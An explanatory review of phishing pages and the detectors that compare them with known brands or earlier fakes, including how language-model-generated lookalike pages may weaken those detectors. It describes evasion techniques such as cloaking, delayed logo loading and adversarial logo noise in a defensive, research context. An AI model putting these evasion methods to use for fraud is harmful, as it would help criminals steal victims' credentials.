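# Phishing detection and AI-generated lookalike pages

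## Phishing pages, detectors and the change that generation brings

Phishing is fraud in which criminals pose as an organisation the victim trusts, such as a bank, a parcel service or a mail provider, to obtain passwords, payments or personal data. Large campaigns usually rely on a phishing page, a web page that impersonates the trusted service and sends whatever the visitor types to the criminals. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, received reports of 1,069,681 phishing sites between April and June 2026, 10.1 per cent more than in the previous quarter (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The real number is probably higher, since some mail systems stop their users from forwarding phishing messages. Johnson (2026), in *IR trends Q3 2026*, ranked phishing as the most common first step in the break-ins that Cisco Talos, a security research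 group, investigated from July to September.

Many phishing detectors check how closely a page resembles known pages. Some flag a page that looks like a brand's but sits at an address the brand does not own. Others compare the page with phishing pages that investigators have already found. Language models can now write a new page for every campaign, or even every visitor, and researchers disagree about how well either method still works.

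### One page, from lure to stolen password

By the time a bank's customer receives a text message with a link about, for example, an unpaid delivery charge, the criminal has already done most of the work. *Catching Phishers By Their Bait* (Bijmans, Booij and colleagues, 2021) traced the steps for fraud against Dutch banks. The criminal first obtains a phishing kit, a ready-made package of page files and scripts. One seller on the messaging service Telegram offered a set of fake Dutch bank pages for 75 euros a week. The criminal then registers a new domain name or hijacks an unrelated website, and rents a server. Finally, the criminal adds a TLS certificate, often free, which puts the padlock in the browser's address bar.

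The customer taps the link and lands on a decoy page that mentions the delivery charge and offers a menu of banks, but asks for no password. The next page has the bank's logo and boxes for a username and password. Bijmans and colleagues suggest that people look less carefully at this page because they already trust the site. The customer fills in the boxes, and a script sends the contents to the criminal by email or through a messaging bot. Some pages then forward the visitor to the bank's real website, so that nothing seems wrong.

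A bank that asks for a one-time code doesn't necessarily stop phishing. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) queried the Telegram bots whose details they found inside a set of phishing kits. Over 101 days they received 8,635 messages, including 425 verification codes sent by SMS and the details of 370 credit cards.

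Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, studied a year of traffic to phishing pages that impersonated one large financial company. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Security companies detected it after nine hours on average, and browser warnings took another seven to reach their full effect, which left about five hours of the campaign. More than a third of the victims' visits came after detection. At least 7.42 per cent of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. The figures come from one brand in 2018 and 2019, but they show that detecting a page on its second day prevents little harm.

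### What a detector can observe, and from where

A detector can examine a phishing page's rendered image, its DOM (document object model) and its domain. The rendered image is what appears on the screen, including the logo, colours and layout. The DOM is the tree of elements that a browser builds from the page's HTML. It includes things the visitor never sees, such as hidden form fields and the address where the form sends its contents. The domain is the registered name in the address bar.

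A phisher imitating a bank has to make the page's image resemble the bank's, or the customer leaves. The code can be almost anything that produces the image, and the domain can be anything except the bank's own. A page that looks like the bank's but is on another domain can therefore be recognized as a fake. A reference-based detector uses this mismatch. It keeps a reference list of protected brands, with their logos or screenshots and their genuine domains, and computes how closely a page resembles each entry. If the score is above a set similarity threshold, it checks the domain. Brands missing from the list have no protection, and by APWG's count criminals impersonated 941 brands in the second quarter of 2026, half of them five times or fewer. Detectors that look for repeats of earlier fakes, usually in the code, work without a list of brands but require examples of those fakes.

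Either comparison can run at several points between the criminal's server and the customer's screen. One is a crawler, a program that visits suspicious addresses automatically. Bijmans and colleagues found addresses for theirs in the public logs of new TLS certificates, scoring each domain name for bank names and suspicious words. This can let a defender examine a page before the first phishing message is sent. A crawler has time for slow comparisons, but a phishing page can often detect it and show it something harmless, which is known as cloaking. Of the 1,300 kits that Ousat and colleagues collected, 600 turned away visitors from listed internet addresses, many of which belonged to search engines, security companies and universities, while 284 had no such defence at all. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, can also block crawlers. According to Microsoft's *Email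 threat landscape* (2026), phishing behind CAPTCHAs rose again in the third quarter of 2026 after a decline.

Phishing addresses reported by crawlers and users go onto a blocklist, which the browser checks before it opens a page. Lookups are quick, but a blocklist can hold only addresses that somebody has already found. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a median of 16.3 days between a phisher registering a domain and the domain appearing on a blocklist. This figure is not directly comparable with the nine hours of Oest and colleagues, because it counts from registration rather than from a victim's arrival, and a domain may lie unused in between. Phishers can also vary addresses easily. APWG notes that a single site may go out under thousands of customised links, and blocking the whole domain is awkward when it belongs to a legitimate service on which anyone can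 publish a page.

A mail filter can examine a message and its link before the customer reads it, but in the invented case the lure came by text message. That leaves detection in the browser, where cloaking is of little use because a page that hides from the customer's browser is also hidden from the customer. Detection there has to be fast. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, put the limit at a few hundred milliseconds, which is too short to look up who hosts a site or how old it is. They also note that detectors that identify the impersonated brand are typically much slower than those that classify a page directly.

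### Counting the errors

The detection rate is the share of phishing pages that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate pages that it flags. Lowering the similarity threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate is of little use for judging a detector without the false positive rate.

Even both rates together don't show how far to trust a warning. That depends on the base rate, the share of phishing pages among all the pages that the detector examines. Write *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. The share of warnings that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is then

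*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose one visit in 10,000 goes to a phishing page, and a detector has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. In a million visits, it would flag 90 of the 100 visits to phishing pages and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate visits. That is about 111 false alarms for each phishing visit caught. Fewer than one warning in a hundred would be correct, and users would soon learn to click through the warnings.

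Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000, or 11 for each page caught, and one warning in twelve would be correct. Improving the detection rate helps far less. A detector that caught every phishing page but kept the 1 per cent false positive rate would raise 100 false alarms per catch instead of 111. For half its warnings to be correct, the original detector would have to flag only about one legitimate page in 11,000.

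Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about programs that detect intruders in computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, and only rarely one in a thousand. These are the two rates used in the example. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, surveyed researchers who had written leading security papers, and 77 per cent of those who replied agreed that the mistake of ignoring the base rate occurs frequently in security research.

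Dalton and colleagues point out that the published results for several well-known phishing detectors came from test sets in which half the pages were phishing pages. They tested four kinds of model on sets with more realistic proportions, holding the detection rate at 90 per cent. The best was a language model that they had trained further on labelled pages. When phishing pages made up 24 per cent of the set, 97 per cent of its warnings were correct. With more harmless pages in the set, the same model's figure fell to 54 per cent when phishing pages made up 1 per cent, and to 9 per cent when they were one page in 2,000.

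### From kits to generated pages

Similarity to earlier phishing pages is a useful signal because criminals reuse code. *Phishing Kits Source Code Similarity Distribution* compared the code of 20,871 kits that forensic teams had recovered from attacks. About 90 per cent of the kits shared at least 90 per cent of their code with another kit. Ousat and colleagues compared the structure of the server-side code in their 1,300 kits, ignoring wording and style, and found that 276 had exactly the same structure as at least one other kit. In 126 kits, the files that blocked unwanted visitors were identical, including their names.

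Phishing kits spare buyers from writing code, and buyers who can't write code can't easily change it. Each copy therefore keeps the file names, odd strings and leftover fragments of earlier versions. Bijmans and colleagues took uncommon file names and strings from 70 kits in 10 families and used them as fingerprints to detect 1,363 live domains. The method still works where kits are in use. In *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026), investigators linked fake university pages through a hidden form field that always held the same value and through the name of the file that received the stolen data.

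These collections have a bias that is hard to remove, because they contain only kits that somebody caught. Ousat and colleagues allow that undetected kits may be more sophisticated. The German investigators started from a single page design, so they would have missed any other designs by the same criminals. The repetition is real, but nobody knows exactly how common it is among pages that were never found.

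A language model removes the economic reason for copying. Given a description or a screenshot of a login page, it can write new code for that page, as 14 models did in *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A generated page, meaning one whose code comes from a language model instead of a kit or the genuine site, does not inherit hidden fields from an earlier page. The nesting of its elements, the names in its code and the wording of its text can all differ from those of the page the same criminal used an hour earlier. Ousat and colleagues call the first appearance of an unfamiliar kit a "patient zero", which detectors trained on past kits handle badly, and if generation worked perfectly, every generated page would be a patient zero.

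Detectors could loosen the similarity threshold until the variants match again, but a looser threshold would also match more legitimate login pages, which vastly outnumber the fakes. Generated pages can vary only so much, because they have to look enough like the bank's page to fool its customers and cannot sit on the bank's domain. A model may also introduce its own recurring patterns across the pages it generates.

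Researchers disagree about how generated pages affect detection. Some hold that detection by visual similarity was failing well before generated pages became a concern. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven visual detectors on real phishing pages and found that they did markedly worse than on curated test sets. Researchers who study generated pages directly are split over whether generation stops detectors from matching new fakes to earlier ones or makes fakes easier to group, because a few models write so many of them. Others expect detectors to keep working if they look for what a phishing page needs, which is a brand claim (the content that tells visitors which organisation the page supposedly belongs to) and a credential request (the part that asks for a password or code). Still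 others would put the defence outside the page, in the domain, the hosting and the login itself, for instance with passkeys, which are credentials that a browser will use only on the domain where the user registered them.

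## Detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands

Most of what changes when a language model writes a page afresh, such as element names and scripts, doesn't affect a reference-based detector if the rendered page looks the same. Generated pages can therefore make detection harder only through their appearance, and how much harder depends on how the detector compares images. A system from 2006 compared the colours of whole pages. Later systems modelled the look of a brand's whole website, then focused on the logo, then added a check for whether the page requests credentials. In 2023, systems began to extend their own reference lists.

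### The rule and its default

These systems share a decision rule, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Expansion and Counterfactual Interaction for Reference-Based Phishing Detection*, set out formally. The reference list *R* consists of pairs (*d*, *r*), where *d* is a genuine domain and *r* is a stored picture of the brand that owns it, either a logo or a screenshot. A brand can have several domains and several pictures. Given a page *w*, the detector extracts the same kind of picture from it and scores that picture against every *r* on the list. Write *s*(*w*) for the highest score, *b* for the brand that produced it and τ for the similarity threshold. The detector flags the page if

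*s*(*w*) ≥ τ and domain(*w*) is not a domain of *b*.

The detector flags a fake PayPal page because it shows PayPal's logo on a domain that doesn't belong to PayPal. It can also name PayPal as the target, which gives an analyst a reason for the warning. A page with the same logo on paypal.com passes because PayPal owns the domain.

If no score reaches the threshold, the page also passes as benign. Yuan, Rado and colleagues, in *I can’t recognize (yet)*, explain this default as a guard against false alarms, since brands change their pages often and most legitimate sites are on nobody's list. Designers seem to have little choice, because a detector that flagged every unfamiliar page would flag most of the web. But "benign" then means very little, because a page gets that label either when the detector has recognised the brand and confirmed the domain or when it has recognised nothing. If a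 small credit union is missing from the list, a fake of its page passes just as the real one does.

The rule also flags a fake Netflix page whose logo best matches Spotify's, because the page's domain isn't Spotify's either. Researchers therefore report separately how often a detector identifies the right brand. A detector that catches many fakes but rarely identifies the brands they imitate is catching them by accident, and it will probably flag legitimate pages by accident too. False alarms also occur when a listed brand uses a domain missing from the list. Ji and colleagues found a list with two of the bank Santander's domains but not a third, santanderbank.

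### Comparing whole pages

In 2006 Anthony Fu, Liu Wenyin and Xiaotie Deng proposed comparing screenshots by the earth mover's distance (EMD). The method shrinks each screenshot to a low resolution and keeps its most frequent colours, along with their positions on the page. One can picture the colours of one page as heaps of earth and those of the other as holes. The EMD is the least work that fills the holes, averaged over the earth moved:

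EMD = Σ *f*ᵢⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ / Σ *f*ᵢⱼ,

where *f*ᵢⱼ is the amount that the cheapest plan moves from heap *i* to hole *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is how far apart the two are in colour and position. A perfect copy needs no work. The detector converts the distance into a similarity score, which is higher for pages that look more alike.

Colours and their positions are weak evidence of who owns a page. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested their own version of the EMD detector in *Phishpedia*. A phishing page whose maker had changed the layout scored 0.921 against the real home page, while a harmless page scored 0.947. Any threshold low enough to catch the fake would also have flagged the harmless page. With one screenshot for each of 181 brands, the detector caught 76.2 per cent of phishing pages, but only 52.0 per cent of its warnings were correct. Half the pages in the test were phishing pages, so this is hardly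 better than guessing. It named the right brand for 27.7 per cent of the fakes it caught.

Lin and colleagues added about 3,000 screenshots of earlier phishing pages to the detector as references, which raised the share of correct warnings to 89.0 per cent and the share of correctly named brands to 96.7 per cent. But the time per page rose from 0.19 seconds to 15.6 seconds, far too long for a check that runs in a browser while a customer waits.

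Abdelnabi, Krombholz and Fritz (2019) designed *VisualPhishNet* to detect pages that imitate a brand without copying any particular page of its site. They collected 9,363 screenshots from 155 frequently targeted websites by following the links on each home page. They trained a neural network to turn each screenshot into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers, so that embeddings lie close together for screenshots from the same website and far apart for those from different websites.

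The training works on triplets of screenshots. Each has an anchor *a*, a positive example *p* from the same website and a negative example *n* from another. The network adjusts its weights to reduce the triplet loss

*L* = Σ max(‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² − ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖² + α, 0),

where *f*(*x*) is the embedding of screenshot *x*, the double bars denote straight-line distance, and the sum runs over all triplets. The margin α, which they set to 2.2, is the amount by which the negative example must be farther away than the positive one. Say the squared distances are 3 to the positive example and 4 to the negative. The order is right, but the loss is 3 − 4 + 2.2 = 1.2, so training continues to push the two websites apart. If the negative example moves out to 6, the expression inside the brackets is negative, the loss is zero and the triplet has nothing more to teach. Most random triplets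 reach that point quickly. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore added a second stage of training on hard cases, pairing an anchor with the most distant screenshot from its own website and the nearest one from any other.

To check a new page, the detector computes its embedding and finds the nearest stored screenshot. Because the detector measures distance instead of similarity, the page counts as a match if the smallest distance is below the threshold rather than above it.

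Abdelnabi and colleagues reported that their detector matched 81 per cent of phishing test pages most closely to a screenshot of the website they imitated. The area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random phishing page as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, was 0.9879. At the threshold they chose, it caught about 93 per cent of phishing pages and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of legitimate ones. If one visit in 10,000 were to a phishing page, those rates would produce about 430 false alarms for each phishing page caught.

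More encouragingly, only about a quarter of the detector's correct matches were near-copies of a stored page. About 40 per cent clearly differed from every stored page, and one had no logo. The detector did worst on crude fakes that looked little like their targets. When Abdelnabi and colleagues showed such fakes to people, only 3.02 per cent said they would trust them, compared with 65.3 per cent for fakes that looked more like the real pages.

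Different companies' login pages tend to look alike, though. *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows that VisualPhishNet confidently matched PayPal's login page to that of the telephone company AT&T, but could not match it to a fake PayPal page with a different design. Accuracy also fell when Abdelnabi and colleagues added 38 websites to the list, from 81.0 to 78.1 per cent of phishing pages matched to the right website.

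### Finding the logo first

A logo identifies a page's owner more directly than colours or layout do, and it usually stays the same when the page changes. PhishZoo, a detector from 2011, searched each screenshot for points that matched points in a stored logo. It often matched the wrong points. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it took 18.2 seconds per page and identified the right brand for 28.5 per cent of the fake pages it detected.

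Phishpedia, their own system, splits the job between two neural networks. An object detector, trained on labelled screenshots, draws boxes around anything on the page that looks like a logo or an input field, and gives each box a confidence score. The system takes the logo with the highest score as the page's identity logo. A Siamese network, so called because the same network processes both of the images it compares, then turns that logo into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The similarity of two logos with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

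cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way. If the best score against the stored logos exceeds 0.83, the system compares the page's domain with those of the matched brand.

Phishpedia compares logos as vectors, so it can find that a logo matches none of its listed brands. An ordinary classifier has to put every logo into one of its known categories, so it would assign an unlisted brand's logo to a listed brand. Comparing vectors also lets a user add a brand by storing its logos and domains, without retraining. To test this way of adding brands, Lin and colleagues trained the network on 130 brands and then added 51 that it had not been trained on. Phishpedia caught 87.46 per cent of the 7,411 phishing pages that imitated the added brands.

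They also decided against the triplet loss. A single brand's logos can look different from one another, and a network trained to pull them together tends to pull together logos of different brands too. Instead, they trained the network to recognise 2,341 brands from a public logo collection, then discarded its final layer and used the vectors that the rest of the network produces. In their comparison, precision fell from 99.13 to 88.61 per cent with triplet training.

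Lin and colleagues tested Phishpedia on 29,496 phishing pages and 29,951 pages from popular websites. It caught 87.1 per cent of the phishing pages and named the right brand 99.2 per cent of the time, and 98.2 per cent of its warnings were correct. That works out to about 470 false alarms, or a false positive rate of roughly 1.6 per cent, which is too high for everyday browsing.

Phishpedia does much better where phishing pages are more common. For 30 days in 2020, Lin and colleagues ran it on websites that had just received TLS certificates. It flagged 1,820 pages, of which 1,704 were phishing. Of those 1,704, 1,133 had not been flagged by any of the more than 70 engines on the scanning service VirusTotal. The 116 false alarms came largely from webmail pages that still displayed the logo of the company whose template they used. Others came from harmless sites with a Facebook or Google logo,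 for instance on a sign-in button. Phishpedia identified these pages as Facebook's or Google's own and flagged them because they were on a different domain.

### Checking for a credential request

A harmless page with a Facebook button and a fake Facebook login page can contain the same logo, but only the fake asks for a Facebook password. PhishIntention, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2022, adds a check for this. It works in four steps:

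1. An object detector maps the layout of the screenshot, marking the logo, input fields, buttons, text labels and other prominent blocks.
2. A Siamese network compares the logo with the stored ones. If no score exceeds the threshold, or if the page is on the matched brand's domain, the page passes.
3. A classifier examines the screenshot and the layout map together to decide whether the page requests credentials. If it does, the system flags the page.
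4. If it doesn't, the system follows the links or buttons most likely to lead to a login form and repeats the process on the pages they open.

The last step is needed because phishing pages don't always open with a form. Liu and colleagues sorted the 29,496 phishing pages from the Phishpedia study and found that 86.1 per cent requested credentials directly and 11.2 per cent linked to a page that did. Another 2.4 per cent needed something else from the visitor, such as scanning a QR code or solving a CAPTCHA, and the system does not handle these. The system works from a picture of the page instead of the HTML because a phisher can rename a form in the code without changing what the visitor sees. Many input boxes are search fields, so checking only for a box classified 60.8 per cent of test pages correctly, against 95.0 per cent for the classifier.

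PhishIntention also uses a different Siamese network. Phishpedia's had trouble with logos that consist mainly of lettering, and confused the Bank of Scotland's logo with that of a Russian company in similar colours. PhishIntention's has an additional branch, taken from an optical character recognition (OCR) model, which reads text in images. With this branch, the network uses the shapes of the letters as well as the logo's general appearance.

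Liu and colleagues tested PhishIntention on 25,403 phishing pages that requested credentials and an equal number of legitimate pages. It caught 90.6 per cent of the phishing pages, and 99.8 per cent of its warnings were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it caught about 90 per cent of the phishing pages, more than twice as many as Phishpedia. The researchers also ran both systems on newly certified websites for two months in 2021. PhishIntention found 1,942 phishing pages and raised 139 false alarms, while Phishpedia found 2,071 and raised 1,033 false alarms. On 3,049 legitimate sites chosen because they displayed a well-known company's logo, PhishIntention had a false positive rate of 5.1 per cent and Phishpedia 45.5 per cent.

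### One Facebook logo, two scores

In their test on 451,514 real phishing pages, Ji and colleagues describe one page with a Facebook logo that shows the effect of the letter-reading branch. They set the threshold at 0.83 for both Phishpedia and PhishIntention.

Phishpedia's best score for the logo was 0.78, below the cut-off of 0.83, so it matched no brand and had no domain to compare with the page's. The page passed as benign, although its address would have shown that it was phishing. PhishIntention scored the same logo at 0.92, identified Facebook and could then check the domain and the credential request. Expressed as angles, the phishing logo was about 39 degrees from its nearest reference in Phishpedia's vectors and 23 degrees in PhishIntention's, with a cut-off of 34 degrees.

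Phishpedia could have caught this page with a threshold of 0.78. But Liu and colleagues found that it already mistook the logo of a company called NSK for Visa's, and a lower threshold would produce more such false matches. They chose 0.87 for PhishIntention, which the Facebook logo would also have cleared. The choice made little difference on their test pages. The F-score, which combines precision and detection rate, stayed within 0.001 for every threshold they tried from 0.83 to 0.93. This suggests few logos in their test scored near the cut-off. The Facebook logo did, so whether a detector catches a page like that depends on the threshold its designer chose.

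### Reference lists that grow

Every design so far depends on somebody having listed the brand. Lin and colleagues argued that a short list is enough, because criminals make more money from well-known names. In their collection, 100 brands accounted for 95.8 per cent of the phishing pages, and Microsoft and PayPal alone for 43 per cent. A list of that length would cover a much smaller share of the brands, since APWG counts more than 900 impersonated brands a quarter. Whether a short list remains enough depends on whether criminals stay with the big names. Many probably will when moving to a new target means building a new kit, but a language model reduces the work involved.

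Liu and colleagues (2023) estimated that a fixed list of known brands could become 31.3 per cent out of date in 15 days. Their system, DynaPhish, runs alongside a detector such as Phishpedia or PhishIntention. It takes over when a page matches no brand on the list and the detector would otherwise let it pass.

When a page shows a logo that is not on the list of known brands, such as a regional bank's, DynaPhish first enters the page's domain and title into a search engine. If the domain appears among the top results and has existed for a long time, the system treats the site as genuine and adds its domain and logo to the list. The reasoning is that phishers send links privately and abandon sites quickly, so their pages are unlikely to become popular. None of 10,000 recorded phishing pages met these criteria.

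If the page fails that test, DynaPhish uses Google's logo-recognition service to name the brand, searches for the name and extracts the logos from the top results. If a popular site's logo matches the one on the suspicious page, DynaPhish adds that site's domain and logo to the list. The ordinary rule then flags the suspicious page because it matches a listed brand but is on a domain the brand does not own. If no popular site has a matching logo, DynaPhish adds nothing.

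If a page has no recognisable brand, the system instead fills in the form with invented credentials and submits it. A real service should reject them, so a page that accepts them is suspicious, as is one that sends the visitor to another domain showing the same logo. An acknowledged weakness is that a phishing page could record a password and then show an error message, which the system would take for a genuine rejection.

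The system was tested on 6,344 phishing kits, which were run on an isolated machine, and 6,309 popular websites. The kits imitated 567 brands, of which 281 were missing from the initial list.

| Detector | Detection rate with the fixed list | With list expansion only | With all of DynaPhish | Precision, fixed list and all of DynaPhish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 44.80% | 56.26% | 74.04% | 99.86%, 98.97% |
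| PhishIntention | 40.98% | 50.74% | 68.63% | 99.85%, 99.84% |

With the fixed list, PhishIntention caught 41 per cent of phishing pages here, compared with 90.6 per cent in its own paper. The kits do not represent what people actually encounter, because each counts once however often criminals deployed it, and this probably gives small brands too much weight. Missing brands were only part of the problem, and Liu and colleagues traced some of the remaining misses to outdated logos and to pages with no brand on them. Expanding the list alone recovered only about 10 percentage points. The rest of the gain came from submitting invented credentials, which does not depend on similarity.

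DynaPhish also slows detection, at first by a median of more than five seconds per page, most of it spent waiting for the network. The delay fell to about half a second as the list grew from 274 entries to 4,177. That is still too slow for a browser that must decide within a few hundred milliseconds, so the researchers recommend extending the list in a separate process from the one that checks pages.

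### What has to be true of the logo and the screenshot

A complete list of brands would not help if the page had no logo. Lin and colleagues checked 5,000 of their phishing pages by hand and found that 70 (1.4 per cent) had none. They argue that such pages are unlikely to work, since a visitor may not know which password to enter. Their example is a page with no Adobe logo that a phishing feed had labelled as an imitation of Adobe. The argument is plausible for a visitor who sees only the form, but weaker if the message containing the link named the company. The sample also contains only pages that somebody had reported.

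If a page has a logo, it must resemble a stored one for the detector to match it. Companies redesign their logos and use several at once, which is why PhishIntention's list held 3,061 logos for 277 brands, about 11 each. A language model that rebuilds a login page from a screenshot may also reproduce the logo imperfectly. The page can then look right to a customer but fall below the detector's similarity threshold, as the Facebook page did in Phishpedia.

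Very small deliberate changes to a logo can defeat a detector. Lin and colleagues added faint noise, calculated to mislead the network, to logos that Phishpedia had matched correctly 93.5 per cent of the time. Three of the four methods they tried reduced accuracy to almost zero. They then replaced a smooth function inside the network with a stepped one, which deprives such methods of the gradients they need, and accuracy returned to 93.5 per cent. Against an attack designed to get round this kind of defence, accuracy was 64.6 per cent when they had altered three layers and 92.6 per cent when they had altered all 17.

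The screenshot must also show what the visitor sees. Cloaking can prevent this, but Yuan and colleagues point out that even when the detector and the visitor receive the same page, the detector may take its screenshot before the page has finished loading. They reviewed 24 papers on visual phishing detection and found only three that stated when the screenshot is taken. In all three it was after about two seconds, whereas an average web page takes 7.2 seconds to load. A logo that loads late is missing or incomplete in the screenshot, so the detector finds no match and the page passes.

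A detector may capture a page before its logo has fully loaded, either because the connection is slow or because the phisher has deliberately delayed the logo. Yuan and colleagues tested this with pages that Phishpedia and PhishIntention had caught every time. When only a quarter of the logo was visible at the moment of capture, both detection rates fell to zero. In a study with 247 people, participants trusted 70 per cent of the altered pages, although they generally noticed something odd when elements took more than three seconds to appear. The researchers also built a browser extension that checks for elements designed to load late and warns the visitor, without sending any data to an outside service.

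## Detectors that read a page's code

A detector can collect a page's code much faster than a screenshot of the finished page, and a logo that loads late doesn't matter. In *PhishLang* (NDSS security conference, 2026), Saha Roy and Nilizadeh timed several detectors on the same 5,000 pages. PhishIntention took a median of 9.9 seconds per page, about two-thirds of it to capture the screenshot. Their own detector, which works from the HTML, took 0.9 seconds.

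Some code-based detectors compare a page with other pages. Others add up warning signs that experts chose, and the newest use a language model trained on the source code of real and fake pages. The drawback of relying on code is that attackers can write it in almost any way and still make the page look like the real one.

### Comparing a page with other pages

A detector can compare a suspected fake with the page it imitates. DOMAntiPhish, a browser tool from 2007, stored the DOM tree of a page on which a user had entered a password. If the user later typed the same password on another domain, the tool compared the two pages' trees and warned the user only if they were similar. This avoided false alarms when people reused a password on an unrelated site. But pages with very different trees can look the same on screen, so a phisher can write a login page from scratch that looks right to the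 customer but doesn't match the stored tree.

A detector can also compare a suspicious page with the website that hosts it, since criminals often put phishing pages on legitimate sites they have hacked. *DeltaPhish* (Corona, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2014 APWG survey in which 71.4 per cent of the domains used for phishing were hacked sites. Its detector compares the suspicious page with the site's home page. A bakery's pages usually share the style, links and language of the bakery's home page, but a fake bank page on the same site does not, so here low similarity is the warning sign.

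The detector makes eleven comparisons of the HTML. Most use the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two sets together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If two pages have three links each and share one, they have five different links between them and an index of 0.2. One classifier uses the eleven results, and another compares screenshots. On 1,012 phishing pages and 4,499 legitimate pages from the same hacked sites, the combined system caught more than 99 per cent of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of the others. It doesn't help against phishing pages on domains that criminals registered themselves. Corona and colleagues designed it mainly to run in a website's own firewall, though they suggest a blocklist service could use it too.

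Corona and colleagues also simulated a phisher who knew how the HTML classifier weighted its eleven results. Altering just one of them was enough to defeat the classifier. To counter this, they used the more suspicious of the HTML and screenshot scores, so that a phisher had to fool both classifiers. With that rule, the detection rate stayed above 70 per cent, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, however many of the HTML results the phisher altered.

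### Likeness measured by compression

Purwanto, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *PhishSim*, compare a page with earlier phishing pages, using an ordinary file compressor. A compressor shortens a file by replacing repeated stretches with references to an earlier copy. If two pages have most of their code in common, compressing them together gives a file hardly larger than one of them alone. Write *C*(*x*) for the compressed size of page *x*, and *C*(*xy*) for the compressed size of the two pages joined end to end. The normalised compression distance is

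NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

The distance is close to 0 for identical pages, because the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed size. It is close to 1 for pages with nothing in common, because *C*(*xy*) is then about *C*(*x*) + *C*(*y*).

Suppose a page and a known phishing page compress to 10 and 12 kilobytes separately and to 13 kilobytes together. The distance between them is (13 − 10) / 12 = 0.25. PhishSim flags a page if its distance from a known phishing page is below 0.251, so this page is just close enough to be flagged. If the two compressed to 14 kilobytes together, the distance would be 0.33 and the page would not be flagged.

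Before compressing a page, PhishSim loads it in a browser and removes the text and comments from the resulting HTML. Only the tags remain, so rewording the page doesn't help a phisher. PhishSim then compares the page with a set of representative fakes instead of every known fake. To build this set, it picks one fake, adds the fake farthest from it, and continues until every known fake is within a distance of 0.251 of a representative. This reduced 9,034 phishing pages to 1,366 representatives, and checking a new page took about 0.3 seconds.

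Two fake Netflix pages had visibly different designs, but the distance between them was only 0.04 because their code differed in a single number used to load the stylesheet. A detector working from screenshots would have to recognise each design separately. But the code of the genuine Netflix page was close to that of another fake, which could cause a false alarm. Purwanto and colleagues suggest exempting known genuine sites from the comparison.

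The researchers took PhishSim's representative pages from older fakes and tested the system on 1,288 fakes that users had reported later, along with 180,302 legitimate pages. It caught 89.75 per cent of the phishing pages, with a false positive rate of 0.58 per cent. That is about 1,050 false alarms for 1,160 phishing pages caught, but if one visit in 10,000 were to a phishing page, there would be about 65 false alarms per catch. A further test combined PhishSim's distance with a simpler one based on how often each HTML tag occurs. This caught 88.4 per cent of phishing pages at a false positive rate of 0.09 per cent, or about ten false alarms per catch at the same rate of phishing visits.

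### The dependence on reused kits

PhishSim works because criminals copy existing phishing pages. Purwanto and colleagues built it on Cui and colleagues' finding that about 90 per cent of 19,066 phishing pages from 2016 were copies or variants of others. Phishing kits are also often copied. *Phishing Kits Source Code Similarity Distribution* reports that about nine in ten of the kits it covered were near-copies of another kit. In 40 per cent of cases the difference was less than about 1,000 names, constants and other programming words, although the kits averaged more than 8,000 lines each.

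A detector that visits a page can use only part of this repetition, because much of a kit runs on the criminal's server and never reaches the browser. When Ousat and colleagues grouped their 1,300 kits by the structure of the server code, the largest group had 17 members, found between November 2022 and February 2023 and aimed at banks such as Wells Fargo and Bank of America. All 17 used the same code to email the stolen data, so an investigator who has the kits can see that they are related. But a browser receives only the parts that vary. The kits showed victims slightly different messages, and some had pages that others lacked.

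Sometimes a trace of the kit does reach the browser, like the hidden form field in the German university case. *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* found no kit with the same traces on GitHub or underground forums, so defenders can sometimes fingerprint a kit from live pages without having a copy of it.

Purwanto and colleagues acknowledge that PhishSim cannot identify a phishing page whose HTML structure is completely new. Regular updates help when kits change gradually. In a simulation that added new representatives each week for about 39 weeks, the detection rate stayed near 90 per cent. Updates do much less against a model that writes new HTML for every page, unless those pages resemble one another, and researchers disagree about whether they do. DeltaPhish should be less exposed, because it compares a page with the hacked site's home page, which doesn't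 change when the phisher's code does.

### Adding up warning signs

A feature classifier needs no earlier copy of the page. Its designers list traits that are common on phishing pages, a program checks a page for each one, and the classifier combines the results. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) describes 22 such features of a page's HTML. One is based on the share of images, links and videos that point to other domains. It is −1 (probably legitimate) when the share is below 15 per cent, +1 (probably phishing) above 30 per cent, and 0 in between. Others depend on whether the page's title contains the site's domain name, or whether a form sends its contents to a different site.

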